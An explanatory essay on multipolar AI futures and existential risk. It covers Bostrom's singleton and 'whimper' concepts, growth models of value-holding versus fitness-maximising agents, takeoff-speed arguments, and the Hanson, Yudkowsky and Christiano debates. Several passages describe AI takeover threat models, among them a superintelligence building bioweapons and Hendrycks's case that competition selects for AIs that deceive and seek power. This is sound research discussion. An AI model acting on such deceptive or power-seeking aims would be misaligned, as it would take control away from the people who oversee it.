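# Multipolar AI scenarios and whether they could be existential risks

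## What a multipolar AI scenario is and what counts as an existential risk

A multipolar AI scenario is a possible future in which advanced AI exists, several powers compete, and none of them controls the rest. The powers may be states, companies, AI systems or alliances among these. People who study the long-term risks of AI mostly use the term to contrast this future with another they worry about, in which one AI, or one group that owns it, comes to rule the world.

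In one unipolar scenario, a single project builds an AI system good enough at AI research to design its own successor, which in turn designs a better one. Within weeks the project is so far ahead of every rival laboratory and army that nobody can stop it, and whoever directs it, whether its owners or the AI itself, dictates the future from then on. In one multipolar scenario, a dozen firms and several governments improve their AI systems side by side, copying each other's advances within months. Over the years AI systems take on more and more of the research, trading, fighting and administration, but they work for different owners with different aims, and no owner gets far enough ahead to give the others orders.

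### One power or many

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

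Under this definition, a singleton can exist without a tyrant or an AI. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic. A friendly superintelligence (a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains) would be one too, provided that nobody else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also describes a singleton with no ruler, based on a moral code that tells its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough agents follow the code, and can detect and punish cheating, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to make world society act towards common goals, that society is a singleton. Life inside a singleton could be as varied as in a liberal democracy, and a machine in charge might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed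 it.

These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, here meaning situations in which all parties would be better off if everyone held back, but no party can safely hold back alone. An arms race is the standard example. The powers in a multipolar world may sign treaties about such problems, but no agency above them can enforce the treaties. If a treaty bound everyone and enforced itself, the world would have become a singleton by agreement. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, defines a multipolar scenario as any in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. This definition is a little too wide, because it includes a world that had slowly agreed on a self-enforcing treaty.

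Arguments that AI could lead to a singleton usually depend on what Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage. Karina Vold and Daniel Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, quote his definition of it as advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", but they use the phrase more loosely, for an AI well above human level in some relevant domain. Here the phrase has Bostrom's meaning.

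An AI system can be very capable without having a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that the copies of one AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity and still not form a strategic unit, because different parties control different copies. A company might sell its system to thousands of organisations, each of which adapts it to its own goals. The copies would then be acting on behalf of much of society. Grace thought this was the usual outcome for new technologies.

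An actor can also hold a decisive strategic advantage without using it. The United States may have done so in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs, though readers of Grace's post disagreed about whether this monopoly was a decisive strategic advantage. One thought that a quick attack on Soviet cities, with more bombs to follow, could have given the United States control of the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

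Takeoff is the passage from AI at roughly human level to AI far beyond human ability. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is a problem because, as Vold and Harris explain, many theorists think a system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals, so a very capable system could have almost any aim. But aligning each AI with the people it serves does not ensure that those people get along. In a multipolar scenario, competition among owners could lead to an outcome none of them wanted, even if engineers solved alignment completely and every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

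### Continuity, speed and the number of powers

Scenarios for the future of AI can differ in whether progress is continuous or leaps far above its earlier trend, how much calendar time it takes, and how many powers remain at the end. These are separate questions, but discussions often treat "gradual", "slow" and "multipolar" as one idea, and "sudden", "fast" and "single winner" as the opposite.

Continuous progress can be very fast. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles steadily every month. Its growth would follow a smooth curve, and anyone could predict next month's value from this month's. After one year the measure would have grown 4,096-fold. If a parliament took two years to pass a law on AI, the systems it regulated would score more than sixteen million times higher on this measure than those it first debated, without any sudden jump. Progress can also be discontinuous but slow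 overall. For example, a field might make no progress for thirty years, improve tenfold in a day through a single insight, and then make no progress for another thirty years.

Whether AI advances by abrupt leaps or smooth growth does not by itself determine the number of powers. If the insight behind a leap gets into the open literature, every laboratory can make the same leap within weeks, leaving as many powers as before. Smooth growth can also produce a single leader. Grace listed three ways a large gap could open between the best project and the next: an abrupt jump, extremely fast progress (which she considered much like a jump), and consistently faster growth in one project than in the others. As an example of the third, suppose two projects start level, and one doubles its ability every month while the other doubles every two months. After a year, the faster one has grown 4,096-fold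 and the slower one 64-fold, so the leader is 64 times ahead even though both grew smoothly.

A singleton might form without a race. Bostrom thought that support for one could build gradually as coordination problems became more pressing, or more quickly after a disaster such as a war with weapons of mass destruction. He noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. He thought intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, though he called the question open.

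The three questions are related. In 2014 Bostrom argued that a faster takeoff widens the gap between the leader and everyone else, which makes a single winner more likely. But this is a claim about probabilities that depends on assumptions about how quickly ideas spread and how governments react, so a slow takeoff would not necessarily lead to a multipolar outcome.

### The two tests: drastic and permanent

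An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, which *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes as either the annihilation of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. A loss is drastic if it takes away most of what the future could have held, and permanent if nobody can later reverse it.

Many terrible events are not existential risks because their effects are not permanent. Bostrom's examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade. He called such events "extremely horrible" but classed them as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. He also classed a small nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, as endurable, although it could destroy the cities attacked. Other losses are permanent but not drastic enough. When the last speaker of an unrecorded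 language dies, the language is lost forever, but nearly everything else humanity might do remains possible.

The emphasis on permanence comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom (2012) took up in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and only the war that kills everyone would end human history. Bostrom estimated that if a billion people can live on Earth at any time for a billion years, and a life lasts about a century, the future could hold 10 million billion (10^16) lives. This was his most conservative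 estimate, since it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers.

The number depends on a moral view that many people reject, that the lives of people who do not yet exist add value in the same way as present lives do. Bostrom also cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases concern for the future on loyalty to a shared human project. On Adams's view too, a catastrophe that ended or crippled the project would be a grave loss.

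Extinction is therefore only one way to meet the definition. Bostrom gives the example of a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused. If this were never reversed, it would be an existential catastrophe even though people survived. His 2012 paper sorts such cases into finer classes, some of which depend on a value judgment. He also uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, so the replacement of our biological species does not automatically count as a catastrophe. This matters in a world increasingly populated by AI systems, because people who think such successors could lead good lives may see no drastic loss in a replacement that others consider a total loss.

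Vold and Harris found little consensus on the precise definition of existential risk. Some researchers include the collapse of global civilisation, and some include suffering on an astronomical scale. Vold and Harris came across only one author who counted extinction alone, although other scholars have described that narrow usage as the most common. Under the narrow definition, a world of competing AIs is an existential catastrophe only if the competition kills everybody, whereas under Bostrom's it can be one while billions of people are still alive.

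Bostrom proposed, as a rule of thumb, that people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He named this rule maxipok. Anyone who follows it will put a harm that passes both tests for an existential risk far ahead of one that narrowly fails. In Bostrom's usage, a risk exists whenever people cannot rule out the outcome on the evidence they have. He counted the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because some people at the time feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have.

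### Whether a world without a winner can fail both tests

Takeover by a single AI easily fits the definition of an existential risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks one fictional case into three steps: a superintelligent AI exists, it creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out. The second step happens on a particular date, after which humanity no longer has a future.

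A multipolar world has no such event, because nobody defeats everyone else. Any catastrophe would have to build up from smaller losses that might each seem bearable. Could those losses add up to one that is both drastic and permanent?

Permanence looks like the harder test to meet, and Bostrom himself gave a reason to doubt that a world of many powers would meet it. When one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and ideas from abroad may filter in. A bad singleton, meaning a single power that rules the world, would have no neighbours to help correct its mistakes in these ways, and the whole world would depend on it.

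Those repairs work, though, when one member does worse than the others. They do little against a loss that competition imposes on every member, because no prosperous neighbour is left to copy or escape to. Bostrom's 2002 paper already had a category for that case, the "whimper", in which an advanced civilisation evolves gradually but irrevocably until the things we value have vanished or survive only to a tiny degree. He warned that such a process might be difficult or impossible to halt once it was under way. If he was right, the catastrophe would date from the point at which turning back became impossible. The people alive then might not notice that they had passed it, but the definition would still apply. Whether competition among AIs and their owners would produce losses of that size, and prevent anyone from reversing them, depends on economics, politics and engineering.

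In 2002 Bostrom listed the erosion of human values by evolution as one of the "whimpers", his term for gradual existential catastrophes, and in 2005 he proposed the singleton partly as a way to prevent it. By 2012 he was describing a technologically mature civilisation that splinters into competing factions, which could lead to wasteful competition among machine intelligences. *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much wider readership, though only one of its fifteen chapters dealt with multipolar scenarios. Contributors to online forums then took up the topic, and GreaterWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* index includes Andrew Critch's much-discussed post "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (March 2021). Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that incremental AI development could cause an existential catastrophe without any single transformative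 advance, by eroding human influence over the systems that run society. Such gradual scenarios have since drawn criticism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) credits them with making the analysis of AI risk more realistic, then examines what two of them leave out.

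## 2002 to 2006: Bostrom's warning about evolution without coordination

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom sorted them into four groups, taking two of the names from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". In a bang, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a crunch, people survive but never reach what he called posthumanity, a society of beings with much greater abilities and longer lives than ours. In a shriek, they reach it, but the result is only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. In a whimper, the catastrophe is gradual.

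AI takeover falls under two of these headings. A badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind is a bang, and one that takes over and pursues faulty goals is a shriek. Bostrom lists competition among many agents separately, as a whimper in which evolution erodes "our potential or even our core values". So twelve years before *Superintelligence*, he already thought an existential catastrophe could happen without anyone taking over the world.

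Bostrom thought the probability of the evolutionary whimper was significant but gave no figure for it. He put the chance of an existential disaster of any kind at 25% or more. The only other whimper he named was conquest by aliens in the distant future, which he thought could be left to later generations. He thought the evolutionary one deserved attention at once, because near-term choices might put civilisation on a track it could not leave.

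An appendix to the paper outlines the reasoning in eleven steps, which Bostrom called a suggestive narrative and not a proof. Human evolution is slow mainly because a human generation takes at least fifteen years or so. AI systems and emulations (software copies of particular human brains that think and work as those people would) could reproduce almost instantly, and they could foresee which traits would win and adopt them right away. Selection that would take biological humans a very long time might then happen quickly. Agents that spent some of their resources on unproductive "hobbies" would fall behind those that did not. There is no guarantee that the most profitable activities would be ones we value, or that they would involve any consciousness.

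### The outsourcers and the drudges

Bostrom (2004) developed this outline into a full argument in *The Future of Human Evolution*. The paper disputes the belief that because evolution has produced minds, language, reason and, lately, rising living standards, we can trust it to continue in the same direction. Bostrom called this view Panglossian, after the optimistic philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide*. He argued first that the past record may be luck. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent life evolved, thinkers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success, so our own record is poor evidence about the odds. Second, he argued that even a reliable trend can change direction.

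He described two worlds to show how this might happen. In the world of the "mindless outsourcers", some people become emulations and make many copies of themselves. Engineers learn to isolate mental modules, such as the one for arithmetic, and connect them with modules from other emulations. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes everybody to standardise. Emulations then begin to buy skills that they used to have themselves. An emulation that can hire a language module has little reason to stay good with words. Eventually it hires an executive module to scan its goals and run its life. Emulations that insist on doing everything themselves gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. The remaining economy may contain structures far smarter than anything alive today, but possibly none of them is conscious.

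Bostrom objected to this world because it would have great wealth and nobody to benefit from it. He did not object to machines replacing biological humans, since he saw no fundamental moral difference between a mind on neurons and a mind on silicon.

The scenario depends on two unknowns. The first is whether bought-in modules would outcompete whole minds. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, so bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind could be most efficient. Bostrom saw no compelling reason to be confident of that, but he left aside the large economic literature on why firms do some things in-house and buy others, which he acknowledged was relevant. The second is whether an agent assembled from modules would lack consciousness, which Bostrom imagined as a possibility but did not argue was inevitable.

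In his other world, "all-work-and-no-fun", the workers remain conscious, but the most competitive way to live is non-stop drudgery. Humour, love, art, games, friendship and sport become rare or vanish because they take time away from work. This scenario does not depend on any theory of consciousness, only on the assumption that enjoyment uses more resources than it brings in.

Evolution might preserve these pastimes, since it produced them. Bostrom thought many of them probably spread as signals, like the peacock's tail, which only a fit bird can grow. Jokes, music and feasts may likewise have signaled health, status or good allies. Advanced agents might go on signaling in these ways, but he gave three reasons not to rely on it. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and agents that copy themselves do not need mates. Agents might also prove their qualities more easily by letting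 an auditor inspect them, much as a lender today prefers bank statements to a Rolex as evidence of wealth. And a lot of display is worthless or harmful. Rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, for example, publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth. He offered these as reasons for doubt and did not claim to have shown that play or music would disappear.

### How a smaller share becomes a loss

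Bostrom's argument contrasts two kinds of agent. Some remain conscious and spend part of their resources on things they value for their own sake. He called them "hobbyists" in 2002 and "eudaemonic agents" in 2004, from the Greek word for a flourishing life. The others, fitness-maximisers, put everything into growth. Bostrom described two ways hobbyists could lose. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's wealth fell towards zero.

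A worked example separates the two. Suppose that both kinds of agent earn 10% a year on their wealth. Maximisers reinvest all of it. Hobbyists spend a fifth of their earnings on things they value, so their wealth grows by 8% a year. At the start the hobbyists own 99% of everything and the maximisers 1%. Each year the ratio of the maximisers' wealth to the hobbyists' rises by a factor of 1.10/1.08, or about 1.0185. To go from 1:99 to 99:1, the ratio has to rise 99 × 99 = 9,801-fold, and that takes

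ln 9,801 / ln (1.10/1.08) ≈ 9.190 / 0.01835 ≈ 501 years.

The two groups are equally wealthy after about 250 years. Throughout, nobody steals or changes character, and the hobbyists get richer every year. After 500 years the hobbyists own roughly 50 million billion times what they started with and spend that many times more on what they value, but their share of total wealth has collapsed.

In 2002 Bostrom thought that with nearly perfect property rights the hobbyists would lose only in this relative sense, and that the outcome "may or may not qualify as a whimper", depending on how much potential had been lost. In 2004 he called it a disaster even if the hobbyists survived, because the maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that the hobbyists could have put to better purposes. The earlier verdict seems safer. The later one assumes that the maximisers' wealth would otherwise have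 gone to the hobbyists, but in the example most of that wealth exists only because the maximisers reinvested. Bostrom granted something close to this in the 2004 paper, when he wrote that robots without feelings could be good for eudaemonic agents overall if they made the total large enough.

A falling share becomes an absolute loss in two situations. The first is when the total stops growing. The example suggests this will happen, since no economy confined to one planet could multiply fifty million billion times. Expanding into space would only delay it. Bostrom pointed out that even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only at a rate proportional to the square of time, and any exponential growth eventually overtakes that. If the total were fixed and the maximisers' advantage stayed as large as in the example, the hobbyists' holdings would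 halve about every 38 years once the maximisers owned nearly everything. The hobbyists could stop the decline by living within their income, provided they could keep what they owned.

In the other situation, maximisers seize the hobbyists' property. They might do this through a coup or a series of small assaults, or by influencing governments to pass laws in their favour. Hobbyists could steal too, but because they are less productive, Bostrom expected them to lose more than they took. Even a merely relative loss of wealth becomes dangerous here, because a group that owns 99% of the world's wealth is likely to have a great deal of say over whether anyone protects the other 1%.

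People disagree about how likely that is. *Superintelligence 18*, a 2015 post in the online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, argues that biological humans in an economy of machine minds would do quite well if they had some capital, did not lose too much of it to theft or clever manoeuvres, and did not multiply too fast. It adds that the risks of failing on these counts "don't seem so large". That is a judgement about institutions, so evolutionary theory can't settle it.

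The shift in this example is slow because the two groups grow at similar rates. Bostrom thought that a population of emulations could double in days, with average income falling towards subsistence unless society limited copying. If the ratio of maximisers to hobbyists doubled every week, maximisers would go from 1% to 99% of the population in a little over 13 weeks. Governments would have plenty of time to respond to a 500-year drift, but they would struggle to respond to a change this fast.

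### Why Bostrom thought only a singleton could prevent it

Bostrom saw two kinds of remedy if evolution would lead to one of these futures by default. One is to stop maximisers from arising, and the other is to change the rules of competition so that hobbyists do better.

Bostrom rejected preventing new kinds of agents from appearing as a main strategy. Agents can learn, enhance themselves and swap modules, so new kinds would keep appearing unless society banned all experimentation, and he thought such a static world undesirable in itself. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead. The strategy would require them to disappear from the population, and he could see no practical and ethical way for that to happen.

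The remaining option is to change the rules. Society could ban outsourcing, but it would then lose all the useful work that outsourcing does. Bostrom preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. In the example above, a tax that cut the maximisers' growth from 10% to 8% would keep both shares constant.

Apart from the danger of robbery, Bostrom gave two reasons to doubt that hobbyists could survive in a free market by paying for their own way of life. First, their values might drift over time, or their descendants might not share them. Second, the long-run survival of beings who enjoy their lives is a public good. A million people may all want it, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

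A single country could impose the tax, but it would then grow more slowly than countries that did not, and selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level". Countries that favoured hobbyists would shrink in importance or drop the policy, perhaps early if they foresaw the decline. Only a singleton, a power with no outside competitors, could permanently choose not to maximise output. Bostrom concluded that if the bad course is the default, a singleton is the only way to avoid "long-term existential disaster".

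He also considered that hobbyists might survive through war. Advanced agents might be able to bind themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance, for instance by letting others scan their minds. Some hobbyists could then negotiate a place in the alliance that went on to win, and the winners could never turn on them afterwards. But a permanent alliance that has no rivals and can enforce its laws on its members is itself a kind of singleton, and war is a more destructive and riskier way to create one.

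In *What is a Singleton?*, published in a journal in 2006, Bostrom named four problems that a singleton could solve: bad evolutionary paths, arms races, a race to colonise space that uses up the resources there, and extreme inequality after one party gains a decisive technological lead. He expected better surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to create, and thought cryptography might make some kinds harder. He added that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever.

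A singleton's permanence also makes it dangerous. A repressive world government that nobody can overthrow is one of the shrieks in the 2002 paper, so a singleton built to avoid one existential catastrophe could turn out to be another. Bostrom acknowledged this in 2004, and left open which policies it made sense to promote at the time. His conclusion also depends on the assumption that evolution leads to these futures by default, and he wrote that we have no strong reason for or against that assumption. He showed that we can't rule these futures out. That is enough to make them existential risks by his definition, but it doesn't help much in estimating how large the risks are.

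### The argument in *Superintelligence* and in Hendrycks

*Superintelligence* repeated much of this in its eleventh chapter, some of it nearly word for word. Under the heading "Unconscious outsourcers?", Bostrom again described emulations handing over their abilities to specialised modules, and he called the extreme result "a Disneyland without children". He also gave AI a larger part. An artificial agent built from scratch would not carry the legacy of an animal brain, and its designers might find a better way to motivate it than pleasure and pain, so both could vanish even without outsourcing. A passage headed "Evolution is not necessarily up" restated the case against the Panglossian view and added the example of play. Young animals play mainly to learn skills they will need as adults, but a machine can start work with skills copied from another machine, so it may have no use for play.

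The book was less gloomy in one respect. Bostrom allowed that joyful eagerness might be the most productive state of mind for most jobs, in which case a competitive economy of emulations could be close to paradise.

The blogger Scott Alexander thought Bostrom was hedging. In a 2014 post on Slate Star Codex, he said he was "pretty sure" that harsh competition among minds that can edit themselves and one another would eliminate everything that was not maximally productive, including love, family, art and hobbies. An agent that did anything less than the most profitable thing could survive only on a starting advantage, which it would eventually use up or rivals would copy. The hobbyists' initial 99% in the growth example is such an advantage. But Alexander assumed that every agent competes directly with many others for survival, and he explicitly put off defending his assumptions. The growth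 example shows that his conclusion doesn't follow if property is secure and resources are still growing. In a part of the post he labelled crackpottery, Alexander also offered what he called a faint glimmer of hope. He suggested that the economic activity of mindless agents might become so regular that it worked like a new physics, in which new creatures could evolve.

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, applied the argument about emulations to AI systems that firms and armies might soon deploy. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread more than others (differential fitness). None of these requires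 genes or bodies, and Hendrycks argued that AI systems would meet all three. Many developers build different systems, new systems inherit designs from old ones or learn by imitating them, and users keep and spread the systems that serve them best in competition. He expected the winners to be AIs that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power, and he thought humanity could lose control of its future as a result.

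This version doesn't depend on brain scanning or a distant future. Bostrom feared that agents would lose their inner lives or their pleasures, whereas Hendrycks feared that they would become selfish towards humans. However, the three conditions establish only that selection will occur, and the traits it favours depend on who does the selecting. Dog breeders have long favoured friendliness, and customers, courts and regulators could favour honest and obedient AIs in the same way. The pessimistic prediction therefore also assumes that competition among firms and states will override these preferences.

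### Exact copies, foresight and Hanson's objection

One objection to Bostrom's warning is that digital agents might evolve little, because software can copy itself without error and a population could therefore keep its goals unchanged indefinitely. Bostrom accepted that error-free copying is possible, since an emulation could check a copy several times before running it. He also suggested a guard against accidental change, in which an agent authorises a trusted friend, or a copy of itself, to undo any self-modification that the agent would have rejected beforehand.

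But perfect copying does not stop selection among types that already exist. In the growth example, the hobbyists' share falls even though nobody mutates. Exact copying preserves the maximisers' traits as well.

The reply does give the hobbyists a better strategy. If they are certain that their goals won't drift, they can save like maximisers now and spend later. After 500 years they would still have their original 99% of the total, and more than 9,000 times the wealth they would otherwise have had. Bostrom had noticed that hobbyists might cut back in anticipation, and he counted this as part of the loss. But agents with stable goals would only be postponing their spending, so long as the competition eventually ends. If there is always another rival to keep up with, they can never start spending. So the reply weakens the claim that good values must die out, but it still depends on something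 ending the competition.

Future people, or their AI advisers, will presumably understand natural selection at least as well as Bostrom did in 2004, and they could agree to restrain it. He thought so too, and his singleton could be a self-enforcing treaty. He and the optimists disagree about whether partial coordination would help. In the growth example it would. If a policy cut the maximisers' advantage from two percentage points to one, they would draw level in about 500 years instead of about 250, which leaves a long time to improve the policy. With agents that copy themselves in days, the same partial measure might gain only weeks.

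Readers of *Superintelligence 18* discussed a scheme in which all the copies descended from one person would count as a single citizen, with one vote, one basic income and responsibility for supporting its own members. Making copies would bring no political power and no extra claim on the state. Another reader objected that the scheme requires a power strong enough to enforce it against everyone, which leads back to a singleton. The objection holds if the scheme has to be universal and permanent, but it's less convincing if a few large powers could each enforce it at home and defend themselves against the rest. Bostrom's argument rules out that possibility only over the very long run.

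Robin Hanson, an economist who has written at length about how an economy of emulations might work, objects to the verdict. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reproduces, he compares people who recoil from such a future to parents about to disown a child. Foragers often despised the ways of farmers, and farmers those of industrial society. We would advise them to look closely at how their descendants lived before rejecting them, and he thinks we should do the same by finding out what people in the new era enjoy, what makes them proud, and what they would criticise in us. If people still feel compelled to disown their descendants after looking closely, he "cannot confidently say" that they are wrong.

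This is a strong objection to the world of all work and no fun. Bostrom described that world by listing the pleasures it lacks, but its inhabitants might find their work absorbing and think our hobbies dull. If they did, much of the loss would be a difference in taste. The advice to see the new era from the point of view of its typical residents doesn't work against the mindless outsourcers scenario, because those residents may not have a point of view.

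## 2014: Why slower AI progress could leave many powers instead of one

Bostrom's warning about evolution applies only if no single power becomes dominant. In chapters 4 and 5 of *Superintelligence*, he argued that whether one does depends mostly on the speed of the takeoff.

In his account, the takeoff begins when a machine matches a typical adult who has the books, computers and other aids available in a rich country. The machine later matches the combined intellect of all humanity, and the takeoff ends when it is vastly more capable than that.

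A slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, gives states time to negotiate treaties, train experts and try out laws. In a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, they can do little more than apply the institutions they already have. In a fast takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, people might not notice anything unusual until it was too late.

The speed of the takeoff also affects how many projects go through it at the same time. In a fast takeoff, the first project would almost certainly finish before any other had started. In a slow one, several projects would probably go through it together, with none far enough ahead to dominate the others. A moderate takeoff could have either outcome. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one.

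### Effort divided by difficulty

His reasoning starts from a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to get further improvement from that effort. Bostrom called the relation merely qualitative, because nobody had specified how to measure intelligence or effort. But it shows that a system can improve quickly either because a lot of effort goes into it or because gains are easy.

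He gave several reasons why gains might come easily around the human level. If researchers lacked only one key insight, the first machine to have it might jump from well below human ability to well above it. A machine that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at a computer's speed, could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. And if the first human-level program ran on an ordinary PC, a million dollars would buy enough computers to run it at thousands of times the scale.

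The effort put into improving the system would probably grow too. At first it would come mainly from people, and promising results would attract more researchers and money. Later the system might contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, a point Bostrom called the crossover.

A small model in the book shows why the crossover matters. Let I be the system's ability. Before the crossover, people supply a constant effort c, and ability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical rate for computing. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if the work gets easier as the system improves, so recalcitrance has to be 1/I. That gives

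dI/dt = cI.

After the crossover, the system adds effort of its own, which Bostrom set equal to its ability:

dI/dt = (c + I)I.

The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and the one after that takes less than five. Ability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and at 18 months the formula gives infinity. Bostrom noted that a real system would run into physical limits before then. Its growth would be smooth until it reached those limits.

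The explosion depends on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. If the system does all the work of improving itself, but recalcitrance (the difficulty of making further gains) rises in proportion to its ability, the extra ability and the extra difficulty cancel out. Ability then grows by the same amount every month instead of exploding. Bostrom acknowledged that nobody knew how recalcitrance would behave near the human level.

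Readers of the book questioned Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to be low. In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's post on chapter 4, one participant asked why a machine that could read extremely fast would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. The same doubt applied to hardware, since a project that could gain from cheap computers would probably have bought them already. Another participant replied that machines below human level might be unable to read at all, which would leave the gain available until one could. Developers have since trained large language models on much of the public internet, long before the models matched people at most work, so the sceptic was largely right about reading and the easy gain Bostrom described has mostly gone.

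Another comment in that discussion agreed that effort would rise once a project looked promising, but pointed out that many projects attract more effort without growing large enough to rival the rest of the world. Bostrom's chapter gave no figures for how large the rise would be or where the crossover would come.

### How far apart rivals have been

The number of powers left at the end also depends on how big the leader's head start is. To estimate that head start, Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

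| Technology | First to succeed | Months until the rival followed |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 |

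He concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. With a gap that long, the leader could complete a fast takeoff before its rival began one. A slow takeoff would last much longer than the gap, so the same head start would matter far less.

Six cases is a small sample, and they differ from AI in ways that could matter. The two superpowers had to build weapons plants and launch sites, which a rival cannot copy quickly, though espionage often helped the one behind. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer parallel, because they need no new infrastructure. In 1976 and 1978, academic researchers discovered two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. The gap was again a few years, but it lasted because the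 British kept their work secret.

Bostrom thought globalisation and surveillance might shorten the gaps between a leader and its rivals but would probably not eliminate them. Even a rival that can watch the leader closely may need months to switch to a better method.

Two projects can also be in takeoff at the same time and still finish far apart. Bostrom imagined a one-year takeoff, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If a rival starts six months after the leader, the two takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover. So several powers are likely to remain only if the takeoff is more than a little longer than the typical gap between projects.

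Copying makes it harder for a leader to stay ahead, and a government might seize, tax or break up a company that got too far ahead. But a follower that falls too far behind may no longer understand what it copies, and the leader may be able to stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. An AI system that did its own research would also have no unhappy employees who could take its secrets to rivals.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought it unlikely that a small group could get far enough ahead. In a note for Grace's reading-group post on chapter 5, he argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them widely than by keeping them to themselves. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, its output would be about ten trillion dollars,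 a modest fraction of the world's.

A reader objected that a project could steal instead of producing, or could aim to control only the most important part of the economy, such as the armed forces. Christiano replied that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it rob everyone else. But he did see one way for a small company to win without first outproducing the world. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource, and the rest of the world didn't see the change coming, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them.

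### Whether weaker AI would already change the world

The argument over whether AI progress would be sudden or gradual is older than Bostrom's book. In 2008 Robin Hanson debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose work Bostrom quotes, and their exchange later appeared as a book. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on the later stages of the dispute, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention helping people make the next, as the steam engine made railways possible.

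Yudkowsky thought people misjudge AI progress because they picture a dull person and Einstein at opposite ends of a long scale. On a scale that included mice and chimpanzees, the two would be almost next to each other. An AI might take years to approach human level and then go from the dull person's level to Einstein's in about a month.

Hanson's doubt came partly from his nine years as an AI researcher. Grace quotes him as saying that in that time he never saw the choice of overall design make a huge difference, compared with other reasonable designs, and that most large systems depended on getting many details right. If that holds for advanced AI, no single project is likely to own the one idea that matters, and progress will be spread over many organisations. *Superintelligence 17*, the reading group's post on multipolar scenarios, describes Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the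 view that such scenarios are more likely.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, took a position between them. He expected AI to transform the world within a few years but without a sudden break. His main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have enormous effects on growth and military power. The best system will therefore arrive in a world full of strong AI, where it is harder for one project to take over.

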